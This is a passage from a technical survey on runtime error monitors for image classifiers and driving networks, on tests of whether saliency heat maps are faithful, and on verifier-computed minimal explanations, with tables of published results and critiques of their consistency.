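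| DeepInfer, modified | 3,938 | 463 | 1,492 | 89.5% | 26.6% | 0.63 |
| Prophecy | 91 | 1,769 | 186 | 4.9% | 2.3% | 0.06 |
| Prophecy, balanced data | 1,511 | 532 | 1,423 | 74.0% | 17.9% | 0.50 |

Prophecy initially had too few errors to learn from because the network classified most of its training images correctly. Training it on equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifications raised its recall, but made it flag about one in six correct classifications.

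The counts are inconsistent. Errors caught and errors missed should add up to the same total in every row, because the network makes the same errors whichever tool monitors it. They add up to 1,955 for SelfChecker, which matches the network's accuracy, but to 4,401 for DeepInfer and to 1,860 and 2,043 for the two versions of Prophecy. The bank-marketing results have the same problem: one network makes 202 errors, but the counts for the three tools imply 538, 648 and 232. Pinconschi and colleagues conclude that DeepInfer performed best on average, but these totals make any ranking of the tools unreliable. The most reliable result is the reproduction of SelfChecker on its own network.

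### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network draws a box around the runway instead of choosing a class. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or if the overlap between the drawn and true boxes was less than 70% of their combined area. All 2,212 test images were synthetic.

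They tested three kinds of monitor, separately and together:

- a flight-range check, which rejects images taken outside the approved range of positions and angles
- an image-statistics check, which compares brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) with the training images
- an activation check, which uses boxes around the values in the layer just before the output

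In the table, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all images. The accepted error rate follows from them.

| Monitor | Errors flagged | Errors missed | Correct results flagged | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Flight range | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Activations | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
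| Flight range and activations | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors catch largely different errors and together remove about half of them. But the monitors also reject 39% of the correct results. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have cut the missed errors from 20.2% to 12.0% of all images, not far from the 10.5% the monitors achieved. Because the monitors reject so many correct results, the error rate among accepted images hardly falls, and more than one in six of these images is still misclassified.

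The flight-range and image-statistics checks do little to catch errors here because the network correctly classifies most of the images they reject. It was right on about 78% of the images outside the approved flight range, compared with 80% overall. The activation check is more selective but catches only a fifth of the errors.

Dario and colleagues then added blur, fog, noise and brightness changes at three strengths, for 15 conditions in all. The image-statistics check rejected every image in five of them. Under the lightest noise, the network still classified 68% of images correctly, but the check rejected nearly all of those too. The activation check instead missed most errors. Its recall was about 20% on clean images and fell to 6% under the strongest noise, when the network was wrong on 82% of images. A developer who tested it only on clean images would have greatly overestimated its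 protection against sensor noise.

Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems. They chose simple methods to illustrate the three categories, so better methods may do well on the same task.

### Thresholds tuned on the test anomalies

A developer who uses fog images to choose the threshold and then tests the monitor on more fog has assumed that the next hazard will also be fog. Dang and colleagues measured how much this assumption matters. They used four scoring methods, including softmax and activation boxes, on six networks, and tested each against nine kinds of unfamiliar or altered images. For every combination, they chose the threshold using four different sets of images:

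1. ordinary images only
2. ordinary images plus the kind of anomaly in the test
3. ordinary images plus the eight other kinds
4. ordinary images plus all nine kinds

Thresholds from the second set did best, and Dang and colleagues conclude that developers cannot expect comparable results without knowing the threat in advance. Adding the eight other kinds did not make up for that missing knowledge and often made results worse. The scores of such varied images spread so widely that the best threshold for the mixture suited none of them well. If the threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend using ordinary images alone. Their statistical tests rank the four approaches but don't measure how many more errors a monitor would miss in practice.

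The measure that the threshold optimises also matters. A common choice is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If 80% of the images in the tuning set are errors, flagging everything gives a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.89, so the search may settle on a monitor that rejects every image. This happened in 116 of 864 experiments. Dang and colleagues avoid it with the geometric mean

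$$g = \sqrt{R\,(1-F)}$$

which is zero if the monitor flags everything. However, g gives equal weight to recall and to the share of correct answers accepted. For the sign classifier, ten more percentage points of recall catch 20 more errors, while ten more points of false alarms reject 980 more correct labels. A developer with a firm limit on false alarms should fix F first and then maximise R.

### Easy anomalies and repeated frames

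Many tests use anomalies that are too easy to detect. Ferreira and colleagues describe the usual method, which combines two image sets with no classes in common, such as digits and photographs. A monitor that separates these sets may still fail on a speed limit sign from a neighbouring country. Asking people to pick out the unfamiliar images doesn't guarantee a harder test, because people and networks struggle with different images, as Guérin and colleagues point out.

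An average over several anomaly sets can also hide a monitor's weakness on one of them. When *Monitizer* (2024), a tool for tuning and comparing monitors, ranked the available methods on a digit classifier, the ranking changed between noise, higher contrast, inverted colours, rotation and unfamiliar characters. Tuning a monitor for one kind of anomaly affected its performance on the others. Evaluations should therefore report the results for each hazard separately, at the one threshold the car will use.

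Frames from the same video can make a recall estimate look more precise than it is. If the 200 errors in the 10,000-image example were independent, the 95% interval for recall would be about 54% to 67%. If they all came from ten physical signs, and the monitor caught every picture of six signs and none of the other four, the interval would be about 31% to 83%. Similar frames also inflate results if some are used to set up the monitor and others to test it. Dario and colleagues avoided this by keeping all images of a runway in the same set, so the 79 test runways were new to both the network and the monitors.

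### What happens after an alarm

Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies don't look beyond the moment the monitor raises an alarm. Whether the alarm helps depends on what the system does next. Handing control to a driver is dangerous if there is little time to react, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. Waiting for the next frame is harmless for a speed-limit display, but it doesn't help if that frame shows the same overexposed sign, the classifier gives it the same wrong label, and the monitor raises no alarm.

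If the display goes blank after every alarm, it avoids showing 121 wrong limits in the 10,000-image example but hides 200 correct ones. Blanking is worthwhile if showing a wrong limit instead of a blank display does at least 200/121, or about 1.7, times as much harm as hiding a correct one. The activation check for the landing monitors breaks even at about the same ratio. Adding the other two checks catches more errors but loses 4.3 correct results for each additional error caught.

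These ratios treat every image separately, but a vehicle acts on a sequence of images. Xiao and colleagues came closer to real use by testing SelfChecker on recordings of simulated driving. For one steering network, it flagged 201 of 203 dangerous situations, but its F1 score of 49.9% implies about 400 false alarms. Because the drives were recorded, the test could not show whether an alarm would have prevented a crash. Ferreira and colleagues describe a more direct method, which runs the same simulated drives with and without the monitor and counts the dangerous events avoided and the journeys interrupted.

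## Testing whether a heat map shows what the classifier used

A monitor's alarm indicates that a label is doubtful, but not which part of the image led to that label. Developers use heat maps to look for that part. A heat map assigns each pixel a number for its influence on the classification and displays the numbers as colours over the image.

Heat maps have two main uses. Before release, developers use them to look for shortcuts, which are features that accompany a class in the training images but have no real connection with it. If most training photographs of 80 km/h signs carry one agency's watermark, for example, a classifier could learn to recognise the watermark, score well on test images from the same agency, and fail on the road. During use, an unusual heat map might be a reason to distrust a single decision.

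Both uses require the map to be faithful. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, a faithful explanation identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. You can't tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, because even a program with no access to the classifier could draw a bright patch on the sign.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

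The simplest heat map is the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels:

$$E_i = \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Here s_c is the score of class c, and E_i is how fast that score changes as the i-th input number changes. The computer finds all 6,912 values of E_i for a sign in one backward pass through the network, the same kind of pass it uses in training.

The gradient describes only very small changes. In the three-pixel network used earlier to compare verifiers, the margin near the original image (0.8, 0.5, 0.4) is x₁ − x₃ − 0.15, so its gradient is (1, 0, −1). The middle pixel's gradient is zero, but lowering that pixel from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the margin from 0.25 to 0.35.

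Gradient maps also tend to look noisy, and several methods modify them. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image, often all black, to the real one. This helps when a score has levelled off, because a feature that matters can then have a gradient close to zero at the real image. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU, which produces crisp outlines.

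Grad-CAM works with the activations of a convolutional layer, usually the last one, instead of the pixels. It gives each array of activations a weight, the average gradient of the class score over that array, and then adds up the weighted arrays:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a^k_{ij}}, \qquad H_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, a^k_{ij}\Big)$$

where aᵏ is array k, N is the number of positions in it and H is the heat map. Suppose a layer has two arrays with weights 0.5 and −0.2. At a position where their activations are 2 and 1, the map shows 0.8. Where they are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6 and the map shows zero.

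Grad-CAM heat maps are coarse. The last convolutional layer of the competition-winning sign classifier outputs 6 × 6 arrays, so its Grad-CAM map has 36 values for an image of 2,304 pixels, and each value depends on a patch of up to 28 × 28 pixels. Such a map could locate a watermark in one corner, but not a particular stroke of a digit.

### Scrambling the weights

If a heat map stays the same when random numbers replace the network's weights, it can't show what those weights do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by randomising the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and comparing each new map with the original. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

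Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test by Adebayo and colleagues because they changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomized, although the signs of the map's pixel values no longer matched those in the original map.

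The test's result can depend on the similarity measure. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Grad-CAM's maps for one large network stayed about as close to the originals, measured by SSIM, as Guided Backpropagation's maps did.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that two unrelated noise patterns get close to the lowest possible SSIM, so a method that outputs pure noise scores almost perfectly on the test. They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the later layers are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to the plain sky behind a sign, later layers can't use the sky, so the map should leave it dark whether the later layers' weights are trained or random.

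Their own comparison contradicts the 2018 ranking. When they covered parts of the image with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect on the output much better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients did. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified test in which each image contained two objects and only one of them determined the label.

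The randomisation test is therefore useful for rejecting a map that doesn't change at all, but it is a poor way to rank the maps that do change.

### Deleting the marked pixels

A deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those the heat map ranks as most important, and records the class score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, which should raise the score quickly if the map is faithful.

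An image can't have missing pixels, so "removing" one means overwriting it, and the result depends on the new value. The table shows this for the three-pixel network, whose original margin is 0.25.

| Pixel | Gradient | Margin with black (0) | Margin with mid-grey (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Overwriting the middle pixel with black has one of the two largest effects, but overwriting it with grey has no effect because it was already grey. Overwriting the third pixel raises the margin with one colour and lowers it with the other.

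In real photographs, a sign with black squares on it also looks like nothing in the training set, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues from examples and theory that the ranking of heat-map methods in deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to the fill. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which introduces a new heat-map method, reports averages over black, mean-coloured and blurred fills. Averaging makes the results depend less on any one fill, but it can hide cases where two methods rank differently under different fills.

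Another benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), deals with the strangeness of altered images by training a new network on images with the marked pixels overwritten. If accuracy still falls, the lost pixels must have carried useful information. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, several heat map methods did little better on ROAR than a random ordering of the pixels.

But because ROAR retrains the network, it measures what a network could learn from the images, whereas the engineer needs to know what the existing network uses. Suppose the sign classifier relies on the watermark and a heat map correctly marks it. Once the watermark is removed, the new network learns to read the digits instead and its accuracy hardly drops, so ROAR would give the correct map a poor score. A later method, ROAD, avoids retraining and fills the gaps so that the image stays close to ordinary ones.

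### Agreement with people

In some evaluations, people outline the object, and the score is how much of the heat map falls inside the outline. This score measures plausibility, which is how well the explanation matches what a person would expect, and is weak evidence of faithfulness. If the classifier uses the watermark, a faithful map falls entirely outside the outline of the sign and scores worse than a map that always marks the centre of the picture.

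The distinction matters especially for GTSRB, where every image is already cropped to the sign. A plausible map may still make a doctor or engineer more willing to accept a decision, which is dangerous if the decision is wrong.

### Whether the tests agree

Recent work suggests that different tests of faithfulness often favour different heat-map methods, which matters to a developer who wants the best one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that common definitions of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of them, comprehensiveness, is the drop in score when someone removes the marked pixels, so a large drop is good. Another, sufficiency, is the drop when someone keeps only the marked pixels, so a small drop is good.

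These can conflict. Suppose a classifier recognises a stop sign from either the complete word or the complete octagonal outline. Explanation A marks the word, while explanation B marks half of the word and half of the outline.

| Test | A: the whole word | B: half the word, half the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the marked pixels | Still "stop" (good) | No longer "stop" (bad) |
| Remove the marked pixels | Still "stop" (bad) | No longer "stop" (good) |

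Both tests are correct, but the classifier has two independent reasons for its answer, and different ways of describing those reasons score highly on each test. Keeping the marked pixels also checks only one way of filling in the rest of the image, whereas a verifier can compute a set of pixels that provably keeps the label the same for a range of fills.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly with one another, and that the method that ranks highest on one often ranks lowest on another. It recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. This discloses more than a single score does, but the developer must still decide which disagreements matter.

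Heat maps are hard to test because nobody knows the correct one for an ordinary network. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark built from small tests of particular behaviours, points out that without known correct answers, most measures give only a rough comparison between methods. Researchers can get around this by building a network so that the correct answer is known in advance.

### A shortcut planted on purpose

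In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a shortcut the researchers had chosen. The networks sorted hand X-rays by age group, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognised ten breeds of dog. To create the shortcut, the researchers added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

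They then confirmed that the network used the shortcut by adding it to test images that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the chosen class. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for any of the three signals.

If a network relies on the tag, its ideal heat map for a tagged image marks only the tag. The table gives the SSIM between this ideal map and the real ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and values above 0.75 as high.

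| Heat map | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the network used it, but they also tended to mark it when the network ignored it. On the dogs, the gradient map of the normal network was closer to the "tag only" ideal than that of the network with the shortcut. Some of this similarity may come from areas where both maps are dark, which SSIM also counts. Still, an engineer who saw a bright tag in one of these maps could not conclude that the classifier depended on it. For the blurred background, no method reliably revealed the shortcut, even though the researchers knew what to look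 for.

Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may never examine an image that contains one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps of the two networks on images without the tag. The similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut.

This part of their evidence is weaker than the rest, because values below 0.42 mean that the maps differed considerably. But a difference alone isn't enough to warn a developer of a shortcut, because two networks can produce different maps for many reasons, and developers rarely have a shortcut-free version to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without shortcuts, and argues that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. Both findings could be true if the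 maps contain traces of the shortcut that a person wouldn't recognise.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They asked the participants whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median answers.

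| Explanation | Normal classifier, not warned | Shortcut, not warned | Shortcut, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Participants clearly rejected the faulty classifier only when they used TCAV, and only after a warning. SmoothGrad heat maps made people more cautious, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a classifier that recognises a tag instead of a dog should get a 1.

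The study covers four heat-map methods, but not Grad-CAM. Its results are still a strong reason not to treat unremarkable heat maps as evidence that a classifier has no shortcuts.

### Shortcuts that heat maps did expose

Researchers have also used heat maps to find shortcuts that nobody had planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the whole output score among the pixels.

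For one classifier, the heat maps of horse pictures were brightest in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in this widely used dataset had a photographer's source tag there, which had gone unnoticed. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the "horse" score, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". The classifier was an older type without convolutional layers. A convolutional network trained on the same pictures used the horse and rider.

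The convolutional network had a different shortcut. The developers had padded the borders of the pictures to make them square. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to identify aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not notice this shortcut when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye.

The researchers found this with SpRAy, a method that computes heat maps for all images of a class and automatically groups similar ones. The aeroplane maps fell into clearly separate groups, and the maps in one group had bright borders. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

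These results fit the later experiments better than they first appear to. A person who looked at single maps and suspected nothing missed the padding, just as the participants in the 2022 study failed to reject the faulty classifier. The method worked when a program compared many maps and the researchers then altered the images to test the suspicion this raised.

A developer of the sign classifier could do the same. The developer picks a candidate shortcut from the heat maps, such as the watermark, pastes it onto signs of other classes, and counts how many labels change. This count is convincing evidence even if the heat map was unfaithful, because it tests the classifier directly. But the test can only confirm shortcuts that someone has thought of, and a shortcut such as a blurred background may never stand out in any group of maps.

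### ThirdEye: heat maps as a runtime monitor

A monitor can also process heat maps without anyone looking at them. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict a steering network's errors and found that heat maps were a better input than the camera images.

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built a monitor that needs no examples of errors. It watches a convolutional network that steers a simulated car along a lane, and works as follows:

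1. Compute a SmoothGrad map for every camera image, using 20 noisy copies.
2. Reduce the map to one number. The options are its average brightness, its average change since the previous image, or the error that a second network makes when it tries to reproduce the map.
3. Take the highest value within a short time window.
4. Raise an alarm if this value exceeds a threshold, which the developers set so that about 5% of windows in normal driving would exceed it.

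The second option may be cruder than it sounds because increases and decreases cancel out in the published formula. The score therefore reflects only the change in overall brightness. If the bright area moved from the road to the trees and overall brightness stayed the same, the score would be zero.

The car left the road 349 times in the test drives. Bad weather or darkness caused a third of these failures, and faults the researchers had built into the steering network caused the rest. With the change score, ThirdEye predicted 98% of the failures three seconds in advance.

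Its precision was only 44%, so more than half of the alarms were false. Stocco and colleagues chose the often-quoted false alarm rate of 5% as a target when they set the threshold, so it is not a result of the test. If each window lasts one second, even that rate means a false alarm every 20 seconds of normal driving on average.

Two of ThirdEye's developers later worked on *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), which compared ThirdEye with other monitors, including SelfOracle and a deep ensemble, on 265 failures from the same simulator. SelfOracle reconstructs the camera image and treats a large error as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. A deep ensemble trains several steering networks from different random starting weights and raises an alarm when their outputs diverge. The F3 score in the table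 combines precision and recall but gives recall much more weight.

| Monitor | Study | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 2022 | 44% | 99% | 85% |
| SelfOracle | 2022 | 31% | 86% | 57% |
| ThirdEye | 2024 | 24% | 88% | 66% |
| SelfOracle | 2024 | 60% | 79% | 75% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 2024 | 78% | 94% | 90% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 2024 | 96% | 94% | 94% |

ThirdEye clearly beat SelfOracle in the original study but lost to it in the later one, partly because the settings differed. Grewal and colleagues gave SelfOracle a stricter threshold, which suited it better, and adjusted the time windows to the actual frame rate of each recording. ThirdEye still predicted failures caused by faults in the steering network better than SelfOracle, with an F3 score of 84% against 57%.

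The ensembles did better than both. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the ensembles consisted of newly trained steering networks, while ThirdEye monitored the original one. Grewal and colleagues also report that ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles because it has to compute a heat map for every image. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image without a graphics processor.

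Neither study tested a classifier, so the figures don't apply to road signs. A heat-map monitor for a classifier would also miss shortcuts learned from the training data. When the tag on the Ferrari made the classifier answer "horse", a monitor would already have recorded the bright spot in the corner as normal for horses.

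## Explanations computed with a verifier

Unlike a heat map, which comes with no guarantee, a verifier can prove that fixing a set of pixels is enough to keep the label the same, however the other pixels change within a stated range.

### Sufficient and minimal explanations

Choose a set A of pixels to hold at their original values, and let every other pixel move by up to ε. A is a sufficient explanation if the label stays the same whatever the other pixels do:

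$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } x'_i = x_i \ (i \in A) \text{ and } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ (i \notin A): \quad f(x') = f(x)$$

where f(x) is the label that the network gives to x. This is local robustness with some of the pixels frozen, so an ordinary verifier can check it.

The whole image is always a sufficient explanation, but a useless one. A sufficient explanation is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any one of its pixels may vary. A minimal explanation may not be the smallest one. If a classifier recognises a stop sign from either the complete word or the complete outline, both could be minimal explanations, even if the outline has half as many pixels. Finding the smallest explanation usually takes too much computation, so the methods below look for a minimal one.

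### One verifier call per pixel

A greedy algorithm finds a minimal explanation in a single pass:

1. Put the pixels in some order, with all of them fixed at first.
2. Take the next pixel and ask the verifier whether the label holds when this pixel and all those already freed may vary by up to ε.
3. If the verifier proves it, free the pixel. If it finds a counterexample, keep the pixel fixed.
4. When no pixels are left to try, the fixed ones are the explanation.

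The algorithm calls the verifier once per pixel, or 784 times for a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit. It never has to return to a pixel it kept, because the set of free pixels only grows and the counterexample that prevented it from freeing that pixel remains possible.

The table shows the algorithm's steps on the three-pixel network at ε = 0.2. Each entry is the smallest margin when the pixel is added to those already free.

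| Order | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.05, free | 0.05, free | −0.15, keep | Pixel 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.15, free | 0.05, free | −0.15, keep | Pixel 1 |

Both explanations are correct and minimal but share no pixels. A minimal explanation therefore need not be unique, and the order determines which one the algorithm finds.

The explanation also depends on the range ε, so it is incomplete unless ε is stated. At ε = 0.1, the label holds throughout the box, so the explanation is empty. At ε = 0.3, checking the pixels in the order 1, 2, 3 leaves pixels 1 and 3 in the explanation.

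### When the verifier answers "unknown"

If the verifier runs out of time or its bounds are too loose, the algorithm keeps the pixel. The explanation may then no longer be minimal, but it is still sufficient, because the algorithm frees a pixel only after a proof.

Suppose the verifier uses only interval bounds on the three-pixel network, again with ε = 0.2 and the order 1, 2, 3. Pixel 1 is freed. For pixel 2, the true minimum is 0.05, but the verifier computes a lower bound of −0.15, so it returns "unknown" and the pixel stays fixed. Pixel 3 then stays fixed too. The result, pixels 2 and 3, is sufficient, but pixel 3 alone would have been enough.

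In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) computed explanations for a convolutional digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs. At ε = 0.25, the explanation of one digit covered so much of the image that they considered it meaningless. They therefore call a kept pixel "counterfactual" if the verifier found an image with a different label, and "unknown" otherwise. They also let the unknown pixels vary in later verifier calls, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same digit, the counterfactual pixels covered only a small area and pointed to a recognisable change into another digit.

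The counterfactual pixels may not be indispensable, since a counterexample may also depend on changes to the unknown pixels. In a nine-input example from the same work, the standard method proved that one input could vary freely, while the new method found a counterexample for it.

### VeriX on digits, signs and a taxiing aircraft

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, ran the greedy algorithm with the verifier Marabou. They changed pixels one at a time, measured how far the class score fell, and had the algorithm try the least sensitive pixels first. At an ε of 5% of the full range, explanations for digits kept an average of 181 of 784 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. For traffic signs at 0.5%, they kept 357 of 1,024 pixels, compared with 384 for a random order. Explaining each digit took about three minutes, and each sign about 14.

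The networks were very small. The digit classifier had two hidden layers of ten units. The sign classifier covered only ten of the 43 GTSRB classes. Its published layer list has no ReLU after either convolution, which leaves 20 ReLUs in the network, compared with 234,300 in the competition-winning sign classifier.

For larger networks, Wu and colleagues replaced the complete verifier with an incomplete one that uses linear bounds and never branches. On a sign classifier with 106,416 ReLUs, each verifier call took 8.5 seconds and each image took about 2.4 hours, and the explanations were larger than necessary. On the small digit classifier, where they could run both verifiers, the average explanation grew from 181 pixels with the complete verifier to 331 with the incomplete one.

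They also applied VeriX to the taxiing aircraft described earlier, using grey images of 27 × 54 pixels. Their network outputs the distance from the centreline instead of a label, so the verifier has to prove that the estimate stays within a set tolerance. At an ε of 3%, computing an explanation took about two minutes for a network with two hidden layers of ten units, and 2.4 hours for a small convolutional one. In the published examples, the kept pixels followed the painted lines but also covered the bottom middle of the image, probably because the network has to detect whether the centreline is there.

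Wu and colleagues suggest that modest changes, such as different brightness in other weather, would therefore not compromise taxiing. This doesn't follow from the proof, which holds the kept pixels fixed, because a change in the weather would alter those pixels too.

### Fewer calls with VeriX+

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) describes a successor, VeriX+, which checks half of the pixels at once. If the verifier proves that the half may vary, VeriX+ frees it. Otherwise it divides that half again. For 1,024 pixels, this takes two calls if every pixel can be freed, but 2,047 if none can. A variant based on an older algorithm, QuickXplain, tries both halves before dividing either. It needs between 11 and 2,046 calls and sometimes finds a slightly smaller explanation.

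VeriX+ also orders the pixels differently, ranking them with the bounds a verifier computes for changes of up to ε instead of trying one replacement value for each pixel. The table compares average results at an ε of 5% for digits and 1% for signs, excluding images whose label was robust without any fixed pixels. All four networks have 20 ReLUs, according to their layer lists.

| Network | Accuracy | VeriX | VeriX+ with binary search |
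|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 93.8% | 187 pixels, 92 s | 180 pixels, 28 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 96.3% | 106 pixels, 439 s | 101 pixels, 42 s |
| Ten sign classes, fully connected | 85.9% | 529 pixels, 615 s | 334 pixels, 150 s |
| Ten sign classes, convolutional | 90.3% | 569 pixels, 1,898 s | 356 pixels, 251 s |

Binary search saved time without changing the explanations, and the new order made them smaller. Even so, each explanation for the convolutional sign network takes four minutes to compute and includes a third of the image's pixels. Successive calls to the verifier are very similar, so Elsaleh and colleagues also applied their method of reusing ruled-out combinations to this kind of task.

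### Freeing pixels in batches with FAME

A program can't test each pixel separately and free all those that pass. In the three-pixel network at ε = 0.2, the margin stays positive if only pixel 1 or only pixel 3 varies, but it can fall to −0.05 if both vary.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free many pixels together by adding up their worst effects. Straight-line bounds give a linear function w·x + b that never exceeds the margin. A set F of pixels can vary together if

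$$w \cdot x + b - \varepsilon \sum_{i \in F} |w_i| > 0$$

With several rival classes, this must hold for each. For the three-pixel network, lower lines of slope 1 give the function x₁ − x₃ − 0.15, which is 0.25 at the original image. Freeing either pixel 1 or pixel 3 can lower this value by up to 0.2, and freeing pixel 2 doesn't change it. A single calculation therefore shows that pixels 1 and 2 can be freed together, which leaves pixel 3 as the explanation.

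FAME first frees the pixels that affect the bounds least. On deep networks, bounds computed with every pixel allowed to vary are too loose to free many pixels, so FAME computes them for images that differ from the original in only a limited number of pixels. It frees a batch, recalculates the bounds and repeats, then tests the remaining pixels one at a time.

The method does not guarantee a minimal explanation. When it finishes, these bounds can't free any other single pixel, but a complete verifier might. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore offer a second stage, in which VeriX+ processes the remaining pixels. They compared the methods on the four networks from the previous table, with the same values of ε.

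| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Ten sign classes, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Ten sign classes, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

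FAME on its own was faster on all four networks, by up to 25 times. Boumazouza and colleagues also claim consistently smaller explanations, but those for the fully connected sign network were larger. The gain on digits is also doubtful, because their run of VeriX+ kept 280 and 160 pixels, while the original VeriX+ work reported 180 and 101. FAME's explanations are larger than those original figures, though the two studies may have averaged over different images.

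FAME's main advantage is scale. Boumazouza and colleagues ran it on a small residual network for CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 2/255, where the exact method ran out of time or memory. One round freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed 476 on average, taking 32 minutes per image on a large graphics processor. They report only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which is odd because its extra step should never reduce the number. With either figure, the explanation still contains more than half of the photograph's pixels, so it hardly narrows down what the network relied on.

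### Explanation size as a warning

An image close to the boundary between two classes needs more of its pixels fixed to keep its label, so a large explanation might indicate an error. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* reports that explanations for the fully connected digit classifier average 177 pixels when the label is correct and 399 when it is wrong.

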